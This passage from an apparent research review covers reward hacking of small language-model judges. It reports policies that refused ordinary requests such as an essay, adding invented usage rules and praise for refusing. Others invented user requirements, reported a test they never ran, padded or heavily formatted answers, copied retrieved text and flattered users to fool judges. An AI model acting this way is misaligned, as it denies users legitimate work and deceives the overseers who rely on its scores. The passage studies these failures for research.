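Static agreement was almost no help in predicting the outcome of these runs. The judge with the highest agreement failed, and three judges that scored about 86, within a tenth of a point of each other, led to three different results.

One reason is that static agreement measures how often a judge is wrong, while training also depends on which answers it misjudges. Raychev and colleagues show this for DPO. Let Δ be the log of the ratio of the better answer's new probability to its old one, minus the same quantity for the worse answer. A correct verdict gives the loss −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, and a wrong one gives −log σ(−βΔ). Their gradients differ by β times the gradient of Δ. The damage from a wrong verdict therefore depends on the pair, and two judges with the same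 error rate can push a policy in different directions.

Static tests can still be informative when judges differ a lot. Across Wang's twelve combinations of judge and policy, judges that were better at telling the policy's correct initial answers from its wrong ones were later fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Wang tested those judges on the policy's own answers, and they ranged from poor to fairly good, whereas the fine-tuned judges in the table are nearly all within a few points of each other.

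### The experiment with pairwise rankers

Liu and colleagues obtained the results above with pointwise judges, but they also ran a smaller experiment with pairwise rankers, using Qwen3-8B as the ranker and Llama-3.1-8B as the policy. After fine-tuning, the ranker agreed with the gold judge on 90.0 percent of pairs without reasoning and 94.8 percent with it.

Each answer's reward was its win rate within its group. This took much more computation than pointwise scoring, which is probably why the experiment covered only one policy and one ranker size.

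Both policies' win rates against GPT-4o kept rising when measured by the rankers used in training. Under the gold judge, the win rate also rose for the policy trained on the reasoning ranker, but it fell for the policy trained on the non-reasoning ranker, and that policy showed severe reward hacking. The non-reasoning ranker was right nine times out of ten but failed as badly as the pointwise judges without reasoning.

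Each kind of run was done only once, so chance could have played some part, though the outcome matches the pointwise experiments. The results don't show whether rankers or pointwise judges resist exploitation better, because one set of runs measured win rates and the other scores from 0 to 9.

### How the policies earned their high scores

The high gold scores came from the unwarranted refusals and invented usage rules described earlier, which the Llama policy used consistently across the 100 examples that Liu and colleagues inspected. The policy refused, indicated that its answer was over, and then added the invented rule and praise for its refusal. In the published example, it refused a user's request for an essay of at least 350 words about personal habits.

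The written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b shows how it was fooled. It treated the invented policy as real, concluded that a refusal was therefore correct, and gave the answer a 9. As instructed, it also checked whether the answer contained anything designed to obtain a high score, and found nothing.

The policy trained on the pairwise reasoning ranker learned a different strategy. It usually attempted the task, but restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. It also inserted many false signs that the text had ended and repeatedly declared its answer complete and correct. In a comparison, an invented requirement makes the policy's answer look obedient and the other answer look careless.

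Both strategies also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 difficult questions, many about programming and mathematics. GPT-4.1 judged each answer against one from a baseline model. The scores below include the benchmark's correction for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on the pairwise reasoning ranker | 90.8 | 86.2 |
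| Llama-3.1-8B trained on the 4B pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

An 8-billion-parameter policy nearly matched o3, one of the strongest models on the list, and far outscored a much larger model from its own family. Without the style correction, the pairwise policy came first on both parts of the benchmark, scoring 99.2 and 97.2 percent.

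One published comparison shows how the pairwise policy won. The user had asked for a short program that takes screenshots from a video. The policy's answer included a program and a false claim that the user had also required certain headings and a particular final word. GPT-4.1 treated these as real requirements and marked down o3-mini's answer for ignoring them. For hard prompts, the benchmark's instructions require the judge to write its own solution before comparing the answers, which should make it harder to mislead. GPT-4.1 did so, but its solution followed the invented requirements and repeated the policy's program. The policy's answer also included instructions to install two packages, even though it said the program needed only the standard library, and it reported a test that the policy could not have run.

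### Do exploits transfer to stronger judges?

The strategies developed against judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters also worked on much stronger models. The small judges may have picked up some of gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning. They had no such connection to GPT-4.1, but both larger models come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5 as the benchmark's judge because GPT-4.1 gave more stable results, so it is unclear whether another company's model would have been fooled too. Transfer also isn't automatic, since the two Qwen policies trained on reasoning judges did much worse on the benchmark than the Llama policy.

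There is better evidence that answers with ordinary mistakes also become more acceptable to other companies' models. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about its answers to school maths problems. The answers were in a format that suppressed reasoning, and only about 20 percent were correct both before and after training. The share of wrong answers that the model accepted rose from 65 to 91 percent. The share also rose when models that had played no part in the training judged the answers, from 57 to 77 percent for Qwen3-14B, from 48 to 57 percent for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and from 76 to 92 percent for Google's Gemma-3-12B. The wrong answers were tidy solutions with incorrect arithmetic, and contained no invented rules or self-praise.

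Wang's results suggest that transfer depends on the judge the policy trained against. Wrong answers that fooled the 1.5-billion Qwen2.5 judge rarely fooled a 3-billion Llama model, but the Llama model did accept some of those that fooled the 3- and 7-billion judges. (The figures for the 7-billion judge are somewhat inflated because they include correct answers that the grading program misread.) A possible explanation is that a weak judge makes errors that other models don't share, while a wrong answer has to be more broadly convincing to fool a better judge. This would also fit Liu and colleagues' finding that the gold judge gave low scores to answers that exploited non-reasoning judges and high scores to answers that exploited judges distilled from it.

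If so, improving a judge makes the remaining exploits harder to find, but also more likely to fool whatever stronger model the developer uses to check the results.

### What a gold score measures

A distilled 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge predicted the gold judge's verdicts well enough that a policy trained against it learned to exploit the gold judge's mistakes. The policy's high gold scores therefore don't show that the distilled judge solved overoptimization. Gold-judge experiments rank small judges by how closely they match one particular model, and distilling that model's reasoning improves the match without necessarily making the small judges better at judging quality.

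This doesn't undermine the results for judges without reasoning. The policies trained against them earned top scores from the small judges and very low ones from the gold judge, and a strong model probably wouldn't lower its scores so sharply if the answers were really improving. The claim that reasoning makes judges more robust is much less secure. Reasoning judges did withstand the cruder exploits, but the researchers collected no human ratings, so it's unclear whether the policies trained on them were ever better for users. In retrospect, the sudden acceleration after 700 to 1,000 steps was a warning sign, since Liu and colleagues interpret it as the point where the policies discovered an effective strategy.

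Raychev and colleagues found the opposite. They trained pairwise judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories, then trained policies on the judges' verdicts with an online form of DPO. The reasoning judges had higher static accuracy at every size, but the judges that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight comparisons. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67 percent of the time. In five of the eight comparisons, the 95 percent confidence interval for the lead excluded zero.

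Even among versions of the same judge, higher accuracy did not always lead to a better policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2 percent accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3 percent.

Part of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues may come from how the reasoning judges were trained. Raychev and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, which had also failed in Liu's runs. They had no gold reasoning to distil, because their gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, also answered without reasoning. The judges without reasoning also faced less optimization pressure than in Liu's experiments. Raychev's main runs lasted about 460 steps and used roughly 88,000 pairs of answers, while Liu's longest runs scored at least 1.2 million answers,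 so a collapse might have appeared with longer training.

The gold judge may also have favoured policies trained against one kind of small judge. In both studies, the small judges that did better reached verdicts the same way the gold judge did, by reasoning first in one study and immediately in the other. Raychev and colleagues say this similarity may partly explain their result. They had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the two kinds of policy. It preferred stories from the policies trained on immediate verdicts in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to an even split to show whether the similarity mattered.

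The gold ratings also did not reflect an obvious flaw. When the policy and the immediate-verdict judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94 percent of the stories from the policy's highest-rated version began with the same line. A judge that is shown only two stories at a time, both written for the same prompt, cannot detect this repetition.

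## Longer answers and heavier formatting in published training pipelines

In ordinary training pipelines, a policy can exploit the judge just by writing longer answers, repeating itself, or adding headings and bold text, all of which can raise its score. Several pipelines since 2024 have used the same small judge, PairRM, which makes it possible to follow the effect from one training round to the next.

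### How PairRM picks the training pairs

PairRM is a pairwise ranker with 0.4 billion parameters from LLM-Blender, the same project as PairRanker. It is built on DeBERTa and trained on human preference data. Given a prompt and two answers, it outputs a single margin, which replaces the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, used PairRM to train policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The policy generated five answers to each prompt, and each answer's score was its average margin against all five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the winner and loser. The researchers ran three rounds of this, each with about 20,000 new prompts. They also used PairRM's ratings on held-out prompts to choose their training settings, which added some further selection for answers that PairRM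 rates highly.

Their method, SPPO, gives each answer its own target. Let P be the answer's average probability of beating the five samples. Training minimizes

(log(new probability / old probability) − η(P − ½))²,

where η is a constant. An answer that wins half of its comparisons should keep its old probability, and one that wins more should become more likely. Wu and colleagues compared SPPO with iterative DPO and with identity preference optimization (IPO), which control only the difference between the winner's log-ratio and the loser's. DPO keeps widening that difference, while IPO aims for a fixed value.

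### Three rounds of training against PairRM

The table gives the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-Turbo judges the policy's answers to 805 prompts against its own. The length-controlled rate estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The last column is the average score on six tests with known answers, including school maths and common-sense reasoning.

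| Policy | Average length (characters) | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Known-answer tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,676 | 14.7 | 17.1 | 65.7 |
| DPO, round 1 | 1,723 | 20.4 | 23.8 | 65.6 |
| DPO, round 2 | 2,028 | 24.5 | 24.2 | 65.4 |
| DPO, round 3 | 2,189 | 23.4 | 22.3 | 64.5 |
| IPO, round 1 | 1,693 | 20.8 | 23.8 | 66.5 |
| IPO, round 2 | 2,660 | 23.4 | 21.1 | 64.7 |
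| IPO, round 3 | 2,760 | 22.5 | 20.1 | 64.7 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 1,855 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 66.7 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 2,019 | 27.6 | 26.9 | 66.8 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 2,163 | 31.0 | 28.5 | 66.4 |

PairRM ranked each new policy above the previous one, whatever the training method. But the average score on the known-answer tests fell in every round under DPO, after the first round under IPO, and after the second under SPPO, though SPPO still finished above the starting policy. DPO's largest drop was in school maths, where accuracy fell from 41.9 to 32.3 percent.

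PairRM's ratings and the length-controlled win rates conflict most for IPO. PairRM rated IPO's third-round policy above SPPO's, although IPO's length-controlled win rate was more than 8 points lower. IPO's answers had grown by 65 percent, and Wu and colleagues concluded that IPO was exploiting PairRM's preference for longer answers.

That is plausible, but this comparison can't establish it, because the runs differed in their loss function but shared a judge, and the researchers did not train against a version of PairRM without the length preference. Another of their results suggests the opposite. When PairRM picked the best of 16 answers from the starting policy, its choices averaged 1,529 characters, shorter than that policy's usual answers (though the sampling settings may have differed). Training settings also affect length. The company Snorkel had trained the same starting model with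 three rounds of DPO using PairRM, and the resulting model's answers averaged 2,736 characters, compared with 2,189 in Wu's version of the procedure.

The falling test scores are also hard to attribute to length. With Llama-3-8B as the policy, SPPO lengthened the answers by only 9 percent, and the average score on the tests with known answers rose every round, from 68.4 to 70.3. Two policies and one judge are too few to say which difference mattered.

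In a smaller experiment, Wu and colleagues reran SPPO on Mistral but estimated each answer's win rate from two samples instead of five, which gives the winner a milder target. The final answers averaged 1,961 characters instead of 2,163. The raw win rate was 2.8 points lower, but the length-controlled rate was only 0.3 points lower. The extra length evidently raised the win rate with the GPT-4-Turbo judge, but there was little sign that the longer answers were better in other ways.

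### Confident verdicts on near-identical answers

PairRM also often predicts a clear win for one of two answers that mean nearly the same thing, a weakness that may matter as much as length. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found this in pairs with a similarity above 0.9, measured with a separate model that turns each text into a vector. SPPO treats PairRM's prediction as a target, so the policy learns to favour whatever trivial difference led PairRM to prefer one answer.

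Their remedy shrinks the target toward one half as the similarity S rises:

corrected P = ½ + (1 − S)(P − ½).

If PairRM gives an answer a 90 percent chance of winning and the similarity is 0.95, the corrected figure is 52 percent. A second term in the loss pushes the policy's internal representations of the two answers apart. In tests with Llama-3-8B, each change helped a little on its own, and using both helped most.

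Chen and colleagues also reported that Llama-3-8B's scores fell over the three rounds of ordinary SPPO, from 31.0 to 29.8 percent on the earlier version of Arena-Hard and from 8.01 to 7.93 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. With the correction, both scores rose, to 31.5 and 8.22. Chen and colleagues call the Arena-Hard result a severe collapse, which seems too strong for a drop of 1.2 points on 500 prompts. Small changes like these can also depend on the scoring method. Wu and colleagues found that SPPO lowered this policy's school-maths accuracy by about 1 point, while Chen and colleagues, using a stricter matching rule, found an increase of almost 2 points.

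The corrected policy wrote longer answers than ordinary SPPO did (2,287 characters against 2,066), although the correction might be expected to discourage padding, since a padded copy of an answer means nearly the same as the original. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval was 6.7 points higher, but its length-controlled win rate was only 2.2 points higher, so about two thirds of the apparent improvement disappears once length is taken into account.

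### How a small preference for length grows

A judge's preference that is too weak to stand out in a static test can still change a policy a great deal over several rounds of training. Suppose a judge's scores and answer length are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.2. Length then accounts for only 4 percent of the variance in scores, and the judge picks the longer of two random answers 56 percent of the time.

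The best of five answers scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so its length is about 0.2 × 1.16 = 0.23 standard deviations above average. If the standard deviation of length is 40 percent of the average, the winner is about 9 percent longer than average and the loser about 9 percent shorter. The table shows how answer length changes for a policy that starts at 200 words, both when training only moves it to the length of its winners and when training also moves it the same distance away from its losers.

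| Round | Moves to the winners' length (words) | Also moves away from the losers (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 219 | 237 |
| 2 | 239 | 281 |
| 3 | 261 | 334 |

The judge's preference is the same in every round, but each round selects among answers that are already longer.

Real policies can overshoot by much more than this. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with a single run of DPO on human preferences, without a separate judge. In one of their datasets, which contained conversations with an assistant, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. The trained policy's answers were about twice as long on average, and many were longer than almost anything in the data. Most of this happened early. The policy reached its highest win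 rate, as judged by GPT-4, in the first tenth of the first pass through the data, and after that only its length and KL divergence kept increasing.

DPO has no explicit judge, but the policy's log-ratios act as an implicit reward. Park and colleagues found that length had little or no connection to this reward on the human-labelled answers, but explained 30 to 46 percent of its variation on answers that the trained policy wrote. A test on the original data would have missed the bias. PairRM may behave similarly, which would explain why it chose fairly short answers from the starting policy but rated IPO's long answers highly, though Wu and colleagues did not check this.

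### Penalties for length

Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract α times the length of an answer from its reward. In DPO this changes the loss to

−log σ(βΔ + α(length of winner − length of loser)),

where σ is the logistic function and Δ is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. With α = 0.01, a winner that is 100 tokens longer than the loser adds 1 to the expression in brackets, as if the policy had already learned part of the preference. At the start of training, when Δ is zero, such a pair changes the policy with a weight of 0.27. A pair whose winner is 100 tokens shorter has a weight of 0.73. Without the penalty, both would have 0.5. The policy therefore learns most from the cases in which a shorter answer won.

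The penalty shortened the answers considerably without a statistically significant change in win rate. Because GPT-4's judgments are biased toward long answers, this result may understate the benefit. Park and colleagues also compared the length-penalized policies with policies that a strong KL penalty had kept to the same average length. The length-penalized policies had win rates nearly 20 percent higher on conversations and nearly 15 percent higher on summaries. A KL penalty is therefore an inefficient way to control length, because it also restricts changes unrelated to length.

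A length penalty is needed more when training runs for several rounds. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 34-billion-parameter judge, which is too large to count as small. After three rounds of ordinary DPO, answers averaged about 5,600 characters, and the researchers found that they contained meaningless repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning. With a length penalty from the second round on, the final average was 2,045 characters.

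| Training | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 17.7 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| DPO on the first round's data | 30.4 | 29.6 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | 57.6 | 45.5 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Three rounds, with penalty | 50.3 | 50.5 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

The policy with the bloated answers has the highest raw win rate of the four. Length control lowers its score by 12 points and puts the penalized policy ahead. The corrected win rate still rises from 29.6 to 45.5 percent over the later unpenalized rounds, which suggests a large improvement, but the same policy got worse on the other two benchmarks. The correction probably removes only part of the inflation, because it adjusts for answer length but not for what the policy learned to write while its answers were growing.

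Even with the penalty, accuracy in school maths rose only from 72.0 percent at the start to 73.7 percent after the first round, then fell to 65.8 percent by the third. Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that length and verbosity differ. A per-token penalty lowers the score for a needed step in a calculation as much as for an empty sentence of the same length. It isn't clear whether this contributed to the fall, because they did not report maths results for the unpenalized runs.

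### Pairs of equal length

Another approach is to remove the length difference from the training data. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, tried this with a judge that preferred shorter essays. A policy with 0.6 billion parameters was asked to write Chinese essays of about 300 characters. GLM-5.3-Flash compared pairs of essays in both orders, and Qian kept the pairs on which the two verdicts agreed. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68 percent of them. After DPO on 240 such pairs, the median essay length fell from 237 characters to 75.

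Qian then trained on 90 pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 30 characters, and the median rose from 75 to 121. The smaller amount of data could account for the whole improvement, because an earlier run on 89 pairs with differences of up to 100 characters had ended at 151. Even within the 30-character limit, the judge still chose the shorter essay 62 percent of the time. Qian attributes this to the judge rewarding a colloquial style, which tends to be brief. A policy that learned this style would write shorter essays even if every pair in its training data were matched for length.

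Adding a term that trained the policy to imitate the winning essays, as well as to prefer them, helped more. With a weight of 0.3, the median length recovered to 173 characters, but most of the improvement in style was lost. A weight of 0.1 kept the improvement in style, with a median of 156 characters. The policy trained with the 0.1 weight won 77 percent of blind comparisons with the original, counting ties as half. That figure comes from 24 pairs across eight prompts, judged by the same model that had labelled the training data. The essays were still only about half the requested length.

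### Padding and formatting

Length alone doesn't show whether the added text is useful. Counting repeated phrases can detect crude padding. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a repetition score for a 4-billion-parameter policy, where lower is better. The score rose from 11.51 before training to 13.58 after training directly on rubric rewards. It fell to 7.52 when the researchers added pairwise rewards and a curriculum together, so either could be responsible. Repetition counts miss padding made of new sentences that add nothing, and they miss other artifacts. One policy trained directly on its own verdicts, for example, inserted stray symbols into its stories in place of words.

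*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) reports a case in which heavy formatting led even a large judge to accept unsupported answers. A 4-billion-parameter policy was trained with GRPO to answer factual questions, with GPT-4o deciding whether its answers were correct. Around step 400, its judged accuracy on a separate set of questions jumped from about 5 percent to about 95 percent, but only 6.7 percent of the responses GPT-4o accepted contained the reference answer. The policy had learned to use headers, bullet points, bold text and labelled background information, and GPT-4o accepted responses in this layout whether or not the facts were right. If a verifier this strong can fail in this way, a small one probably can too. How often this happens is unclear, because three other policies trained in the same project, and the same policy trained with other mixtures of rewards, showed nothing unusual.

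A length-controlled win rate does not correct for a judge's preference for heavy formatting, since a well-formatted answer can be short. Arena-Hard's style correction adjusts for headings, lists and bold text, but not for non-stylistic exploits such as invented requirements.

Rewards made of fixed rules can have the same weakness, and the cause is easier to see in them. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for a model that transcribes scanned pages. The reward's formatting tests check only whether the model reproduced the page's styling. Without a penalty for extra styling, a model could raise its score by styling every line.

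*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a policy that earned reward for formatting while getting the problems wrong, and recommends multiplying the format reward by correctness instead of adding the two. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and good formatting earns 0.2. If the points are added, a tidy wrong answer earns 0.2 and an untidy one earns 0, so a policy that can't solve the problem is still rewarded for formatting. If they are multiplied, both answers earn 0. This works well when a program can check the answer. It helps much less with essays, which have no such check, and it would not have helped with GPT-4o, because the formatting had corrupted its judgment of correctness.

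### When a formatting penalty increases copying

Penalizing one exploit can make a policy more likely to use another. Two recent examples involve retrieval-based answer generators, which write answers from passages returned by a search.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) examines a faithfulness reward, the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the passages. A policy can raise this score by copying sentences instead of writing its own. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. With a penalty on copying, the policy declined to answer most questions. Every standard method the researchers tried raised the reward, but two language-model judges that compared whole answers did not prefer any of the resulting policies to the untrained model.

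Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, tested a formatting penalty directly by training policies with and without it, and with and without a cleaning step, using the same six random seeds for each combination. The copy rate was 0.27 with cleaning alone and 0.99 with the formatting penalty. This may be partly because the penalty levels off, so further bad formatting doesn't lower the reward once an answer has reached the maximum penalty. Because the seeds were matched and the conditions varied separately, the experiment is much better evidence of cause than a comparison between pipelines. However, no small judge took part in the training. The rewards were lexical proxies, low-compute measures based on the words in an answer, which stood in for the criteria that judges of such systems use. The experiment therefore shows how policies respond to a flawed reward and a penalty, but not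 how easily they fool a learned judge.

The copying made answers less accurate. On a set of medical research questions, counting only answers that the policy stated itself, average accuracy fell from 0.51 before training to 0.21 after it. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more were less accurate (correlation −0.74). A judge that checks only whether the passages support an answer would still rate the copied text as highly faithful. One widely used faithfulness measure returned no score for 28 to 41 percent of answers from the policies that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7 percent for the untrained model, so its averages left out many of the answers that most needed checking.

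Some of the gaming was fairly harmless. Policies that repeated the question inside a marked section of the answer lost no accuracy. Nagori found that accuracy fell when copied text replaced the answer, but not when the policy stated its answer first and then added copied text as padding.

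## Tests for flattery and plausible wrong answers

A policy can also raise its score through the content of its answers. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy. A judge that rewards it is responding to the user's beliefs, but judges also accept confident, plausible errors unrelated to those beliefs. Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the judge prefers an answer that agrees. If the preference disappears when the user asks neutrally, the judge was rewarding sycophancy. If the judge still accepts "Sydney", it is accepting a plausible error.

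Agreement is often the right response, so a fair test of flattery shouldn't penalize all of it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement, where an answer endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected or qualified.

### Changing one feature of an answer

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested judges on pairs of answers that differed, as far as possible, in a single feature. To test for sycophancy, they had a language model rewrite an answer to make it flattering, then rewrite the result to remove the flattery. They compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. The 100 questions all expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Three people judged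 each pair, and their majority choice served as the standard.

People chose the flattering version about half the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which compared the answers directly, chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. Four trained pointwise judges with 2 to 27 billion parameters chose it slightly less often than people did, but often in different pairs. Their choices differed from the human majority in 40.6 percent of pairs, while random choices would have differed in about 50 percent.

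Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the judges on extra pairs. To make these, they took pairs in which neither answer had a given flaw, added the flaw to the rejected answer, and kept the other as the winner. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vague answers and 17.1 for jargon, but for sycophancy it rose to 44.4 percent. The researchers attributed the rise to overcorrection, since the judges had already been choosing flattery less often than people. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so a general accuracy test would not have revealed the improvements or the setback.

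Some of the flattery in this test only praised the question, which does not make an answer less accurate. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a judge favors flattery than of whether it accepts false claims. The researchers also did not train a policy against these judges. The commercial models compared pairs of answers while the trained judges scored single answers, so the difference between the two groups could come from the training, the models or the format of the verdict.

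### The same judges, scoring and comparing

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used each of four general-purpose models as both a pairwise and a pointwise judge to isolate the effect of the format. They first recorded which of two answers to an MT-Bench question each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, more elaborate or more sycophantic style, with instructions not to change its facts or errors, and the judge decided again. The table shows how often the preference flipped.

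| Judge | Assertive, pairwise (%) | Assertive, pointwise (%) | Sycophantic, pairwise (%) | Sycophantic, pointwise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 33.3 | 9.5 | 34.0 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 41.0 | 11.0 | 37.5 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 42.5 | 7.0 | 32.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 25.5 | 8.5 | 36.0 | 10.2 |

Across all three styles, about 35 percent of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9 percent of pointwise ones. Larger judges were not consistently better.

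A flip is not always a mistake, because these questions have no official ranking of answers and the "sycophantic" rewrites were mainly more polite and supportive. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program could check. When both answers followed every rule, the judges gave them identical scores in 85 to 93 percent of cases. In direct comparisons, they declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent of cases, although the instructions allowed ties. When one answer broke one or two rules but sounded more assertive, the two large judges became much worse at picking the correct one in direct comparisons, while their pointwise accuracy hardly changed.

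A likely reason is that a pairwise ranker comparing two equally good answers has only style to choose by. But some of the pointwise advantage may simply come from coarse scoring. A judge that scores from 1 to 7 and gives most answers the same number is insensitive to small improvements as well as stylistic tricks. Such a judge could still mislead training, because GRPO magnifies small score differences within a group. A stylistic preference that rarely changes a score can therefore have a strong effect when it does.

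There is little direct evidence from training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared pointwise and pairwise scoring, using the same judge and competition-style maths problems. The policy exploited the pairwise judge faster, because the judge chose between solutions partly on grounds other than correctness. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the judge harder to fool with an incorrect one. The run was preliminary, but its result agrees with the static tests. Both pointwise and pairwise non-reasoning judges failed in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so pointwise scoring probably delays exploitation at best.

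### Sycophancy under optimization

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an early study by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), analysed 15,000 human comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

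They then optimized answers against the judge that had helped train the company's Claude 2 model. This judge is probably much larger than those discussed so far. Best-of-n with up to 32 samples made answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, the policy became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to give warmer feedback on work the user liked. It was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning.

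Sharma and colleagues also tested the judge on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive, sycophantic answer endorsing the misconception to a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45 percent of the time. A similar judge had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 samples, so these answers were far more persuasive than typical ones and are a reasonable stand-in for what a heavily optimized policy might write.

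Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization increases sycophancy. With a KL penalty of weight β, the share of answers that endorse a false belief rises if and only if the average of exp(r/β), where r is the judge's score, is higher among endorsing answers than among correcting ones. Under light optimization (a large β), the share rises if endorsing answers have the higher average score. Under heavy optimization, the comparison depends mostly on the highest scores in each group, so the direction can reverse.

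Best-of-n behaves similarly. In an invented example, 30 percent of a policy's answers endorse the user's false belief. Nine in ten of those score 0, and one in ten is persuasive enough to score 4. The other 70 percent of answers correct the belief and score 1, so corrections average 1 and endorsements average 0.4. With four samples, the share of selected answers that endorse the belief falls from 30 to 12 percent, because the four nearly always include a correction and rarely include a persuasive endorsement. With 32 samples, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one is a persuasive endorsement, which is then selected because it has the highest score. A developer who tested only light optimization would conclude that this judge reduces sycophancy.

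Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that judges often scored agreement and correction differently, and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting just enough reward from answers that endorse a user's false belief to stop sycophancy from rising. This requires a reliable way to recognize such answers, which is much of what the judge was failing to do.

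Later work suggests that human labels are a weaker source of the problem than the 2023 study implied. In three preference datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These gaps were often largest where agreement was appropriate. In one exception, voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

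A judge's instructions can add a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics rewarded it anyway. The social harmony rubric, for example, favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. For each value, the researchers used GRPO to train one 3-billion-parameter policy under a rubric that emphasized the value and another under a rubric that emphasized its opposite.

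After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent under rubrics that emphasized the values, 36.9 percent under rubrics that emphasized their opposites, and 37.9 percent under a neutral rubric. The difference between the paired rubrics grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000, so longer training might have widened it further. These values are not typical, since the researchers picked them from about 3,600 because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. Twenty values chosen at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

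Much of a model's sycophancy may also develop before any judge is used. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, sycophancy had reached at least 92 percent of its level after preference training in every comparison. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. One of the largest increases came after a further stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, when agreement with users' opinions in the OLMo 3 family rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent. The study doesn't show that judges are harmless under heavy optimization, because its preference training used fixed sets of pairs, which is milder than a thousand steps against a live judge.

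### Convincing wrong answers in school maths

Plausible wrong answers are easier to measure, because in some subjects a program can check whether an answer is correct. In the earlier experiment where Qwen3-4B trained on its own verdicts, Zhou measured the damage with a "hidden anchor", a held-out audit in which a program compared each final answer with a reference answer that neither the policy nor the judge ever saw.

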